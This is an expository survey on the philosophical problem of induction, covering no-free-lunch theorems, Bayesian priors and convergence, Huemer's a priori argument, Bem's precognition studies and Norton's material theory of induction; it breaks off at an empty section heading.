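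Campbell and Franklin could reply that our knowledge of the warehouse gives us a reason to think this sample is unrepresentative. That is true, but if we knew nothing about the warehouse, we would still have to decide whether ten white balls were a sign of a white barrel or of an unusual sample. Henderson, following the philosopher Ian Hacking, attributes the mistake to confusing two meanings of "high probability". The mathematics shows that people who say "my sample matches" will usually be right, but not that each of them should believe it after seeing her own sample. We need Bayes' theorem and a prior to show that, as the philosopher Patrick Maher also argued.

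A sceptic with the equal-sequences prior can therefore accept everything Williams and Stove proved. Before looking, she agrees that her sample of 1,000 ravens will very probably match the population, since she expects about half the ravens in each to be black. When all 1,000 turn out to be black, she still expects about half the others to be black, so she concludes that her sample is one of the rare ones that do not match.

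### No free lunch

Computer scientists came across the equal-sequences prior when they asked whether some learning algorithms, or rules that turn data into predictions, are better than others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a result now called a no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, for any two algorithms, each predicts new cases better than the other in equally many possible situations.

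Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with three bowls of oatmeal. Each morning we predict whether the day's bowl will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier ones tasted. There are eight possible histories. There are also 128 possible algorithms, since an algorithm has to specify a guess for each of the seven records we might have when we make a prediction. One algorithm always predicts a tasty bowl, another predicts that today's bowl will be like yesterday's, and a third predicts the opposite. Each of the 128 gets this record over the eight histories:

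| Wrong predictions out of three | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

Whatever has happened so far, the next bowl is tasty in half of the histories that remain possible, so either guess is right in half of them. If all eight histories are equally probable, each algorithm will be wrong half the time on average.

Wolpert applies his theorem to cross-validation, in which researchers set aside some of their data, test several algorithms on it and use the one that does best. An "anti-cross-validator" uses the one that does worst, much as a counterinductivist would. By the theorem, this works better than cross-validation in as many situations as it works worse.

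Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that we can conclude all algorithms are equally good only if we treat all situations as equally probable. This assumption is the equal-sequences prior again, which Carnap described as a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". Under this prior there is nothing to learn from the past, so all algorithms do equally well.

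In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert denies that he was recommending this prior. He uses it to show that we can't defend an algorithm without assuming something about which situations are likely. Assuming only that they are not all equally likely isn't enough, because some unequal distributions favour cross-validation and others favour its opposite. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert is no more justified in assuming an equal distribution than his critics are in assuming an unequal one. They accept a weaker conclusion, which requires no distribution. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

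But they point out that many standard algorithms need more than data. The user also has to supply a model, such as a list of rules that she thinks worth considering, and the algorithm picks the rule that has made the fewest mistakes so far. If there are *M* rules on the list and *n* cases in the data, the chosen rule's expected rate of error is higher than that of the best rule on the list by at most

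√(ln *M* / 2*n*)

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 cases, this is less than two percentage points. An algorithm that picked the rule with the *most* mistakes would come equally close to the worst rule on the list. So relative to a given model, the usual algorithm is clearly better than its opposite, but it may still do badly if every rule on the list is poor.

The proof assumes that old and new cases come independently from the same unknown source, an even stronger assumption than exchangeability. Wolpert also objects that guarantees of this kind cover only how well an algorithm does on average over all the data a given source might produce, whereas we have one particular set of data and do not know the source. The Williams-Stove argument had the same weakness, since it showed that most samples match their population, but we wanted to know whether ours does.

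Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't claim to have answered Hume. If we ask the user why her model is good, she will probably appeal to what people have learned about similar cases, and we can then ask what justified those earlier conclusions. They expect these questions to lead almost at once out of machine learning and back to the original problem of induction.

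## Do a scientist's starting probabilities need a justification?

Someone who gives every sequence of colours the same probability can watch a hundred white balls come out of an urn and still think black as likely as white on the next draw. Her arithmetic is correct, so if she is making a mistake, it is in her starting probabilities. A chemist who expects her thirteenth sample of bismuth to match the first twelve also has starting probabilities. She would probably defend them by citing earlier experience with other metals. In *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, Huemer argues that such appeals to earlier experience cannot go on forever, and that science therefore depends on a priori justification.

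### The regress of priors

With a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood ratio of 100, the chemist ended with a credence of about 0.917 that all bismuth melts at 271 °C. If her prior had been one in a million, the same readings would have raised her credence to only about 0.0001. So the readings justify her conclusion only if she is justified in not starting from one in a million. She doesn't need to have thought about any of these numbers. Huemer assumes only that people aren't justified in believing something that their evidence leaves very improbable.

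His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless evidence entails a conclusion, it makes the conclusion probable only in combination with suitable priors.
2. Logic, mathematics and the meanings of words do not rule out the unsuitable priors.
3. If earlier evidence justifies the suitable ones, it does so only in combination with suitable priors of its own.
4. Nobody has an infinite series of earlier pieces of evidence.
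5. So either some credences in synthetic claims are justified a priori, or no one can justify a conclusion by reasoning beyond what they have observed.

The chemist may have based her prior on the melting points of lead, tin and silver. But these supported a claim about metals in general for her only if she already thought it fairly plausible that metals have fixed melting points. We can ask where that credence came from, and keep asking the same question back to infancy, when she had no earlier evidence to appeal to.

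Huemer prefers the first option in step 5. If someone asks a chemist what water consists of, she should say hydrogen and oxygen, not "No one knows." He adds that empiricism became popular largely because of the success of science, so it would be odd to give up scientific knowledge to save empiricism. This won't persuade a convinced sceptic, but most empiricists are not sceptics.

Russell had also argued that induction depends on an a priori principle of induction. Empiricists can reply, as Carroll's dialogue suggests, that people can use a rule properly without having any beliefs about it. Huemer thinks this reply, whether or not it is right, does not affect his own argument, because the credences he has in mind are in ordinary claims, such as that the hundredth shamrock someone looks at will be green, and not in claims about rules. He considers these credences much closer to premises than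 to rules of inference.

The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. A person needs, among other things, a conditional credence, such as a high credence that the next shamrock will be green given that the last hundred were. This is hard to distinguish from a readiness to infer the next shamrock's color from the color of the last hundred, and an empiricist may say that such a readiness needs no more justification than a rule does. But people who project "grue" are just as ready to infer that the next shamrock will be blue, so the empiricist has to explain why their readiness is worse than ours.

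### Could water be sodium and uranium?

When chemists burn hydrogen in oxygen, they get water with the same mass as the gases used up. When they pass an electric current through water, hydrogen and oxygen bubble off, and the mass of these gases equals the mass the water loses. Most people would say that these experiments show what water is made of.

Huemer imagines someone who thinks water is a compound of sodium and uranium. She says that when hydrogen burns in oxygen to form water, the hydrogen turns into sodium and the oxygen into uranium, and that passing an electric current through the water turns them back. Her theory is consistent with both experiments. We might object that no one has ever seen a flame turn one element into another, but she will say that people see it whenever hydrogen burns.

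She breaks no rule of probability. The rules fix the probability of a result given a theory only when the theory entails that the result will or won't happen. The ordinary theory of water doesn't entail the results of these experiments, since water could have been made of hydrogen and oxygen even if nobody could separate them. She can therefore assign the results a higher probability on her theory than on ours, and conclude that they favour sodium and uranium. So even which theory the experiments support depends on credences she had beforehand.

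Physicists know a great deal about how hard it is to turn one element into another, and this counts heavily against her theory. But each of the experiments they learned this from also has a strange alternative explanation. An empiricist who dismisses those explanations as far-fetched is relying on a low prior for them.

### Experiments on seeing the future

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that he took to be evidence of precognition, the ability to sense future events. FORRT's open textbook *Feeling the Future* describes the first, in which 100 students each guessed 36 times which of two curtains hid a picture. A computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, the students were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Eight of the nine experiments passed the usual tests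 of statistical significance.

Huemer writes that when he heard of Bem's results, he thought the theory was false and the results were due to chance, because he already considered precognition extremely improbable.

The psychologists Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey put numbers on this reaction. As Medical Xpress (2011) reported, they calculated that Bem's experiments should multiply anyone's odds in favour of precognition by 40. The effect depends on where a person starts:

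| | Odds before | Odds after | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone undecided | 1 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.976 |
| A sceptic about precognition | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 25,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00004 |

Both become more confident of precognition, but their credences end up further apart than before. Rouder and Morey sided with the sceptic, because they knew of no plausible mechanism for precognition and thought it conflicted with physics and biology. Four independent sets of results as strong as Bem's would have changed the sceptic's mind, since together they would multiply the odds in favour of precognition by 40⁴, or 2,560,000.

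Later experiments did not supply them. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, repeated one of Bem's memory experiments three times, with 150 people in all. Chance alone would produce results at least as strong as theirs 83 per cent of the time. In 2023 a group that included both believers and sceptics repeated the curtain experiment in several laboratories, and *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* reports that 49.89 per cent of the guesses were right. However, Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016), in *Feeling the future*, combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and estimated an effect almost as large as the one in Bem's original work.

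The last result did not settle the matter either, because people also disagree about likelihood ratios. If psychologists' usual methods often produce positive results when there is nothing to find, ninety mostly positive experiments are not very surprising even if precognition is impossible. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* quotes a researcher who said that Bem persuaded very few scientists of precognition but made many of them distrust the way psychologists do experiments. They treated his results as evidence against their own methods, which was reasonable only if they already thought faulty methods far more likely than precognition.

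An empiricist can say that this low prior came from experience, since earlier claims of psychic powers often turned out to be hoaxes or failed when others tested them. Huemer accepts that this may be true. But the earlier failures count against a new claim only for someone who already expects new cases to resemble old ones, so we are back at step 3 of his argument.

### A rule with no priors

Perhaps scientists could avoid priors by basing their credences on the evidence alone. The simplest such rule, the straight rule, sets the probability of an outcome equal to its observed frequency. If *m* of the *n* shamrocks observed so far have been green, the probability that the next one is green is *m*/*n*.

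Huemer objects that the rule contradicts itself. Suppose we have seen three shamrocks, which were green, brown and green, and we want the probability that the next two will both be green. He applies the rule in two ways:

- One shamrock at a time: the probability that the fourth is green is 2/3. If it is, three of the four will have been green, so the probability that the fifth is green will be 3/4. Multiplying these gives 1/2.
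- In pairs: we can form three pairs from the shamrocks we have seen, and in only one of them are both green. So the probability that the next pair is all green is 1/3.

This is somewhat unfair to the straight rule. Its defenders can reply that the rule applies only to single observations, and that Huemer's second calculation uses every shamrock twice. With this restriction, the probabilities for the next two shamrocks are 1/2 for two greens and 1/6 for each of the other three results. These add up to 1, so the contradiction disappears.

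But the restricted rule also fails in another case. After the first green shamrock, it assigned a probability of 1 to the second being green, and the second was brown. Conditionalisation gives no new probabilities after an event that had probability zero, because the formula would divide by zero. The defenders would also have to explain why we should count single shamrocks and not pairs, just as they have to explain why we should count green things and not grue ones.

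Huemer's more general argument is that a rule of this kind either agrees with no coherent prior, and so breaks the laws of probability, or agrees with some coherent priors and conflicts with others. Laplace's rule, for instance, puts the probability of two more green shamrocks at 3/5 × 4/6, or 2/5. Anyone who prefers 1/2 needs a reason to reject Laplace's prior, and the regress starts again. A good reason that did not rely on observation would refute empiricism.

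### Any coherent prior will do

Subjective Bayesians deny that anyone has to justify a prior. They hold that a person may start with any coherent credences, meaning any that obey the laws of probability, as long as she then updates them by conditionalisation. Henderson notes that philosophers have largely given up looking for an a priori argument for one particular prior, and that many are content with the subjective view.

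Coherence is a kind of consistency. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.6, and so is her credence that it won't. She should think 60 pence a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, and for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays £1.20 and gets £1 whether or not it rains. Ramsey argued in the 1920s that the laws of probability extend logic to partial beliefs by ruling out conflicts like this one. An empiricist can accept these laws just as she accepts logic, and the starting credences need not trouble her, because nobody claims they are correct.

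On this view, though, a scientist's conclusions seem to depend on her personality as much as on her data. Subjective Bayesians usually reply that the influence of the prior fades as evidence accumulates. Two people who start with different opinions about an urn and watch the same draws will come to agree about it. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) defends the Bayesian approach in this way, and describes agreement between people as arguably the best substitute we have for objectivity.

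The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem about this in 1962. It concerns two people who receive the same evidence, piece by piece, and update by conditionalisation. As *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) explains, it also requires that:

- neither gives a probability of zero to anything to which the other gives a positive probability;
- their credences are countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an endless list of incompatible possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

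Both people can then be certain in advance that they will come to agree about the future. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) measures their disagreement by the largest difference between their credences in any one claim, which shrinks towards zero as the evidence grows.

Laplace and the person who gives all colour sequences the same probability fail the first condition, even though both think that any finite run of colours is possible. She is certain that the proportion of white balls will settle at one half in the long run, while Laplace, who spreads his credence evenly over all proportions, gives that a probability of zero. So the theorem does not apply to them, and if every ball is white they will never agree about the next one.

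*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that we can expect convergence only among people who already share substantial assumptions about the world. It also quotes Leonard Savage, one of the founders of subjective Bayesianism, who admitted that his theory did not guarantee agreement on all questions among honest people, "even in principle".

Even when both conditions hold, the theorem sets no limit on how long agreement will take. Two people who use Carnap's formula, one with *k* = 1 and the other with *k* = 1,000,000, satisfy both conditions. If every ball is white, they need to see about 98 million balls before their credences that the next ball will be white are within one percentage point of each other.

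### Convergence and divergence

Huemer's main objection would stand even if every pair of scientists met the conditions. The theorems imply that any two suitable priors would lead to similar credences given enough evidence. But however much evidence there is, some pair of priors would still leave the credences far apart. Scientists have only the evidence collected so far, and evidence that nobody has seen yet can't justify a belief. So the theorems don't show that today's evidence supports a theory regardless of what anyone happens to think.

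With a likelihood ratio of 100, Bayes' theorem gives:

| Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

The first three people now almost agree, while the last still thinks the hypothesis has only about one chance in a hundred. Someone who wants to end up at a particular credence between 0 and 1 can divide the corresponding odds by 100 to find the prior odds she needs. So, as Huemer points out, if any prior is allowed, any posterior is too. Some Bayesians have proposed that no one should give a probability of zero to a theory that scientists take seriously, but this rules out only priors of 0 and 1.

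A subjective Bayesian can answer that real scientists do not have such varied priors. People with similar brains and training start from similar opinions, which explains why they now agree about water. This may well be true, but on the subjective view the sodium-uranium theorist has still reasoned from the evidence as well as any chemist.

The subjective Bayesian might accept this and say that "justified" always means justified relative to someone's priors. Huemer replies that this confuses having a reason for a belief with being committed to it. A person who believes something for no reason is committed to whatever follows from it, but this does not give her a reason to believe what follows. He imagines someone who starts out almost certain that there are eleven purple lions within a million miles of her, and who defends this by saying that no law of probability forbids it. If her prior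 gives her no good reason to look out for lions, it is hard to see how the chemist's prior, which has the same defence, could help justify the chemist's beliefs about bismuth.

### Certain to succeed

According to other convergence theorems, a Bayesian will reach the truth, and not just agreement with others. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, discusses one that the mathematician Paul Lévy published in 1937. It applies to any yes-or-no question that an endless series of observations would settle. A Bayesian with countably additive credences is certain beforehand that her credence in "yes" will approach 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

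The certainty is her own, because the theorem uses her prior to calculate the probability that she will succeed. Zaffora Blando says that the theorem gives no outside guarantee, but thinks it does show that a coherent person can't consistently doubt that she will learn from experience. That conclusion seems too strong. The person who treats all colour sequences alike also satisfies Lévy's theorem, because she is certain that she will know each ball's colour once she has seen it, yet she never learns anything about the balls she has yet to draw.

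*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) argues that theorems like this one are an embarrassment for Bayesians. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) Suppose someone sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it is periodic, meaning that one block of digits repeats forever. Any finite beginning could continue either way, so she keeps an open mind, in the sense that whatever she has seen, some further digits would bring her credence that the string is periodic to at least 1/2, and others would bring it below 1/2. We can then construct a string that never lets her settle on an answer, by showing her digits that bring her credence to at least 1/2, then digits that bring it below 1/2, and so on without end.

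Belot proves that, in one mathematical sense, most strings have this effect on her, yet she has to assign a probability of zero to meeting one. He grants that any other open-minded method would also fail on most strings. But he objects that Bayesians cannot even admit that they might fail, which he calls a kind of arrogance.

The strength of this argument depends on what "most" means. In Belot's sense, the proportion of heads does not settle at one half in most endless series of coin tosses, though anyone tossing a fair coin should be practically certain that it will. So a Bayesian can reply that even if most strings would fool her in this sense, that has little to do with how likely she is to meet one.

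In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), Huttegger replies instead that Belot's worry largely disappears if we consider a very large but finite number of observations. Other philosophers have tried to allow for modesty by giving up countable additivity, but *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that the credences they propose can make a person certain of something false.

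Whoever is right about arrogance, the theorems cannot justify a prior, because someone whose prior favours "grue" is just as certain as we are that the evidence will lead her to the truth.

### A logic without justified premises

The British philosopher Colin Howson thought that Hume was right about induction and that Bayesians should say so. *Hume's Problem* (Howson 2000) argues that every good inductive argument needs an assumption that favours some possibilities over others before the evidence comes in, and credits Hume with discovering this. In a Bayesian argument, that assumption is the prior. Howson held that no one can justify a prior in any absolute sense, and he used the example of green and grue emeralds to show that evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if our priors allow it.

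Howson claimed to have solved the problem of induction, because he thought that inductive reasoning could be sound even if its conclusions were unjustified. Logicians judge a deductive argument only by whether its conclusion follows from its premises, not by whether anyone has proved those premises. Howson treated a scientist's priors as premises, her posteriors as conclusions, and conditionalisation as the rule for getting from one to the other. In his words, "you must put synthetic judgements in to get synthetic judgements out".

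This gives an unusual answer to Huemer. Howson can agree that evidence supports nothing without a prior and that no observation ultimately justifies the prior, but deny that anything else justifies it. He can then say that the chemist is justified in her conclusion about bismuth only relative to her starting probabilities.

Howson said he was developing Ramsey's work, but Ramsey was less satisfied with consistency. In a 1926 paper, Ramsey distinguished a logic of consistency from a logic of truth, which would tell people how to think so that their beliefs fit the facts. He considered conditionalisation as a logic of truth but rejected it because its results would be justified only if the initial credences were, and he thought it meaningless to ask whether they were. He preferred to judge habits of reasoning by whether they mostly lead to true opinions, a view close to later reliabilism.

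De Canson (2025) interprets Howson's view more sympathetically in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*. She defends his starting point with an idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who said that inquirers can't begin by doubting everything and have to start with the opinions they already have. On this approach, people have to justify changing their beliefs, but they don't have to justify the beliefs they hold now unless they have some real doubt about them. If that is right, Huemer is wrong to demand a justification for the chemist's first credences, and the problem of induction is about how she should revise them.

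But de Canson argues that Howson's solution still fails. Suppose someone's credence that a die will show a six, given that it shows an even number, is 1/3. When she learns that it has shown an even number, conditionalisation requires her to have a credence of 1/3 that it shows a six. In general, it requires people to keep as much of their old opinions as the evidence allows. This is a good rule only if there is some reason to keep those opinions, and there is none if they are mere prejudices. So anyone who says that people ought to conditionalise has already endorsed those people's priors, which is what Howson hoped to avoid.

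She finds the same assumption in a well-known defence of conditionalisation by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace. They proved that people who plan to conditionalise can expect their later credences to be more accurate than if they followed any other plan. But people calculate this expectation from their priors, so it is unjustified if their priors are.

Howson could retreat to a weaker rule. De Canson distinguishes the rule that someone with a given prior ought to adopt a certain posterior from the weaker rule that she ought not to combine that prior with a different posterior. The weaker rule is closer to deductive logic, where we may not accept the premises of a valid argument and reject its conclusion, but may give up a premise. But someone who follows the weaker rule can escape an unwelcome result by abandoning her prior. After a hundred white balls, the person who treats all colour sequences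 alike may switch to Laplace's prior, and Laplace may switch to hers. The weaker rule provides no way to judge which of them has improved, so it gives us no reason to expect another white ball.

This leaves Bayesians with the choice that de Canson describes. They can keep conditionalisation as a guide to what people should believe, but then they need a reason to think well of people's priors. Or they can look for another account of how people should learn from experience.

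### Which priors are rational?

Rationalists say that some priors are better than others and that we can know this a priori. They then have to say which ones are better, and nobody has managed to do so in general. Huemer admits that he cannot say how probable it was, before any observations, that water would turn out to be made of hydrogen and oxygen. He is fairly sure that the prior probability of the theory of evolution is below 90 per cent, but not sure whether it is above 1 per cent.

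He replies that rationalists don't need exact figures. They need only hold that, for many scientific theories, reasonable priors lie between a lowest value above 0 and a highest value below 1. If the limits are 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a likelihood ratio of 100 brings everyone close to agreement. This also explains why we find it easier to say how probable evolution is now than how probable it was at the start, since the range of reasonable opinion has become much narrower.

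The 0.1 is only an illustration. It could not be a general minimum, because at most ten incompatible theories can each have a probability of 0.1 or more. Even someone who knew all 118 elements and knew that water contained exactly two of them would have 6,903 pairs to choose from. If she gave each pair the same prior, a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of hydrogen and oxygen would raise her credence in that pair to only about 0.014.

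A much lower limit would still be useful. Suppose no reasonable person may give a certain theory a prior below 0.0001. Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 100 in the theory's favor, would then bring every reasonable person to a credence of at least 0.99. A subjective Bayesian can't guarantee this, however much evidence there is, because she permits priors as close to zero as anyone likes. So rationalists can allow a great deal of initial disagreement if they can also limit likelihood ratios. Without such limits, the sodium-uranium theorist could start with a permitted prior and still take every experiment as evidence for her theory.

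It is harder to say how we know where the limits are. Huemer relies on careful reflection and on his version of the principle of indifference, but people who project "grue" would draw the limits differently. Anyone who appeals to what seems reasonable on reflection has to hope that these people will eventually agree.

Huemer answers that an unsolved problem is a weak reason to reject a theory. Philosophers have not defined knowledge either, yet few conclude that nobody knows anything. He finds it far easier to believe that there are rational priors no one has yet described than that no one is justified in thinking water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. Most people would agree, but a scientist who accepts his argument still has no way to check whether her own priors are rational.

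## Does each induction rest on its own local facts?

Some philosophers of science think each induction relies on facts about its own subject, and that Hume and most of those who replied to him went wrong by looking for one assumption behind every induction. A chemist asked why twelve samples are enough to determine the melting point of bismuth will talk about metals, not about priors or the course of nature, and these philosophers think she has the right idea.

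### From "each" to "all"

In 1988, the American philosopher Elliott Sober accused Hume of a quantifier-shift fallacy. An example of this fallacy is inferring that some woman is everyone's mother because everyone has a mother. (In symbols, it is the step from ∀*x*∃*y* to ∃*y*∀*x*.) Sober agreed that every induction presupposes something about the world, but he denied that they all presuppose any one thing, such as the Uniformity Principle.

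As Norton (2024) recounts in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Sober pointed out that when someone asks why past sunrises support our belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, we cite a theory of planetary motion. If they ask why we accept the theory, we cite other observations and theories. Sober treated appeals to simplicity the same way. A biologist who prefers the simplest family tree for a group of species relies on an unstated empirical belief about evolution, for instance that complicated organs rarely evolve twice.

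But Sober thought that Hume's sceptical conclusion still stood, even though the argument for it was faulty. If observations support a hypothesis only with the help of a background theory, present observations can never by themselves support a belief about anything beyond the here and now. Henderson's point that we can restate the argument without the Uniformity Principle supports the same conclusion, because we can ask what justifies the theory of planetary motion, just as Hume asked what justifies expecting bread to nourish us.

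Okasha (2001), in *What did Hume Really Show about Induction?*, was more hopeful. Anyone who follows a fixed rule of induction assumes that the world is arranged in a way that suits the rule. An empiricist should hold such assumptions only provisionally, so Okasha thought it less than fully rational to follow any fixed rule. If scientists follow none, the sceptic has no rule to ask them to justify. He considered Bayesian changes of opinion and Popper's method of testing theories without induction as descriptions of what scientists do instead. Norton thinks this gives up too much, because it implies that scientists make no inductive inferences.

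### Bismuth and wax

Norton wanted to keep inductive inferences and give up only the universal rules. He first set out this view in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), where he compared bismuth with wax. A chemist who has melted a few samples of bismuth can conclude that all bismuth melts at 271 °C. Even after melting many lumps of wax, she can't conclude that all wax melts at the temperature she found. As with "green" and "grue", the form of the two inferences can't explain why only one is good. The difference is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

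Norton says the fact about elements *warrants* the inference about bismuth. He includes the word "generally" because there are exceptions such as sulphur, which has several solid forms with different melting points. The chemist therefore takes a small risk, and her inference is still ampliative even if she states the fact about elements as a premise.

Norton also has a general argument against universal rules of induction. An inductive conclusion says more than its premises, so for any rule there are circumstances in which it would mislead us. Whether we can safely use the rule therefore depends on the facts of our circumstances. For example, inferring from past snowy winters that future winters will be snowy is reasonable where the climate is stable, but not where it is warming. By contrast, "past and future winters are snowy, so past winters are snowy" is a good inference anywhere, because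 of what "and" means.

Mill tried to combine all these local facts into one universal fact when he wrote that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, though he admitted that the description is difficult to find. Norton replies that a description can avoid exceptions only by being too vague to tell us anything.

Norton makes the same objection to treating probability as a universal logic of induction. After 1,826,213 successes in a row, Laplace's rule gives odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the next trial will succeed too. But Norton thinks nothing warrants using probabilities if we know only that there were successes, and not what they were successes at. He also thinks probabilities can't represent evidence that has no bearing on a claim, because such evidence should give little support to either the claim or its denial, and their probabilities can't both be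 low if they must add up to 1. If he is right, Huemer was wrong to assume that the chemist must have started with some prior for her law about bismuth. But her evidence still needs a warrant, and we can ask where she got it.

### Facts that nobody knows

Norton holds that whether an inference is good depends on the facts, regardless of what anyone believes about them. Ruth Weintraub objected in 2016 that a chemist with good reason to think bismuth is *not* an element would not be justified in generalizing from a few samples. Norton accepts this but says the fault is in the chemist's beliefs, not in the logic of the inference.

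In 2019 Alexander Jackson raised the case of eighteenth-century astronomers, who based their predictions on Newton's laws. Norton requires a warrant to be true, and Newton's laws are not quite true, so these astronomers seem to have had no warrant. Norton answers that Einstein's theory of gravity gives the same results as Newton's where gravity is weak. The predictions therefore had a true warrant, although nobody knew it until the twentieth century.

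Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, argues that good induction must require more than that certain facts hold, whether or not we have any reason to believe them. If that were enough, the problem of induction would not trouble anyone. A defender of a universal rule could say, much as a reliabilist does, that the rule is good because we happen to live in a world that suits it. Norton can still object that simple universal rules fail, as "generalize from a few samples" does for wax. But that would only show that his opponents describe induction badly, not that he has a better answer to Hume.

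Norton does say that to establish fully that evidence supports a conclusion, scientists must also establish the facts that warrant the inference. These are claims about the world too, so scientists need further inductions to support them, and further facts to warrant those inductions.

### Why nobody can build a perpetual motion machine

Norton follows one of these chains backwards. We are certain, without testing every design, that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, one that keeps doing work without any supply of energy. The fact that energy is conserved warrants this certainty. To find out what supports energy conservation, Norton turns to a popular lecture that the German physicist Hermann Helmholtz gave in Karlsruhe in the winter of 1862–63.

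Helmholtz went through the known ways of doing work one by one, including clock weights, water mills, crossbows, gunpowder, steam engines, burning and fermentation, batteries and electric motors. In each case he found that when a capacity for doing work disappeared in one form, it reappeared in another. He could rely on many earlier experiments, including James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces, Henri Victor Regnault's measurements of the physical properties of steam, and Michael Faraday's studies of the chemical effects of electric currents.

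Later physicists added to this support by showing that energy conservation follows from Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² then combined energy conservation with the conservation of mass, which Lavoisier had relied on in chemistry, so evidence for either law became evidence for the other.

Norton admits that this reads like the first chapter of a dreary textbook, and he thinks it should. In Popper's regress, there are soon no further principles to cite, but anyone who asks which facts support an induction keeps finding further facts from ordinary science.

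Norton therefore denies that any single thing justifies induction. He compares the search for one to the search for a vital spirit that makes matter alive. Biologists never found such a spirit, because life consists of many chemical processes working together. He thinks we have likewise justified induction once we have justified each induction in a mature science by the facts behind it. A sceptic will ask where these justifications end.

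### Do the facts become more and more general?

In 2020 Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn argued that justifying inductions by local facts eventually requires something like the Uniformity Principle. A claim about bismuth needs support from a claim about elements, which needs support from a claim about matter in general, and so on.

Norton replies that scientists do not build their theories in layers, with the particular at the bottom and the general at the top. One of his examples is the astronomer Edwin Hubble, who announced in 1929 that galaxies are moving away from us at speeds proportional to their distance. Hubble knew the speeds of 46 galaxies but had independent estimates of distance for only 24. He based most of those estimates on assumptions that still needed support, such as that the true brightness of galaxies clusters around a typical value. The 24 galaxies fitted his law reasonably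 well.

For the other 22 galaxies, Hubble used the law and their speeds to calculate their distances, then used those distances and their apparent brightness to calculate their true brightness. The results clustered as he had assumed. He had used particular galaxies to support a general law, used the law to find the distances of other galaxies, and used those distances to support a general assumption he had needed at the start.

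The example shows that a warrant need not be more general than the conclusion it supports. Hubble also relied on a great deal of physics, and assumed that light from distant galaxies obeys the same laws as light on Earth. But physicists support those laws with experiments on particular lamps and gases, so here too the reasoning leads back to particular cases rather than to an ever more general principle.

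### The first induction

A harder question is how anyone could have made the first induction. Kelly and the philosopher of science John Worrall both raised it at a symposium that Peter Achinstein organised in 2008. Norton had suggested in 2003 that the chains might end in "brute facts of experience". Worrall answered that such facts are presumably about particular things, and that somebody must have made a first generalization from them.

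Kelly asks us to consider everything people knew just before they learned anything by induction, including what they had observed, what they could deduce from it, and whatever they could know a priori. To make their first induction, they needed to know a fact that would warrant it. But people learned all of Norton's examples of such facts, including the uniformity of elements, at least partly by induction. Unless the first warrant was innate or came from rational insight, which Norton does not believe, people had to know something by induction before they could learn anything by induction.

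Norton concedes that his original account did not deal with this. He now answers that scientists can begin with a hypothesis, supposing without adequate evidence whatever general fact would warrant the inference they want to make. They must later support that hypothesis or give up what they inferred from it.

He illustrates this with the composition of water, which contains about 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If a water molecule has one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, an oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much, and if it has one hydrogen atom and two oxygen atoms, 4 times as much. Chemists could calculate the weights of atoms from the formulas of compounds, or the formulas from the weights, but at first they knew neither. They settled the matter more than fifty years after John Dalton proposed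 his atomic theory.

They did it with two hypotheses. Amedeo Avogadro supposed that equal volumes of gas, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. Two litres of hydrogen combine with one litre of oxygen, so if the molecules of both gases have the same number of atoms, water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom. Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit supposed that atoms of different solid elements need about the same amount of heat to warm up by one degree. Chemists could then estimate an element's atomic weight from the heat needed to warm a given weight of it. Around 1860 Stanislao Cannizzaro showed that the two methods agreed. For mercury, both gave an atomic weight about 200 times that of hydrogen. Each hypothesis now had support from the other and from the measurements.

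Norton compares such hypotheses to the wooden frame that holds up the stones of an arch during construction. Once the last stone is in, the stones hold one another up and the builders can take the frame away.

The philosopher Julien Tricard objected that we have made only finitely many observations, so we need some metaphysical principle to get from them to laws that cover infinitely many cases. Replying to reviewers of his book in 2025, Norton said that a provisional hypothesis serves the same purpose without the metaphysics. This explains how people could begin to reason inductively without any a priori knowledge. But their conclusions were *justified* only if they later found real support for their hypotheses, and that support came partly from other hypotheses.

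### Circles that scientists can correct

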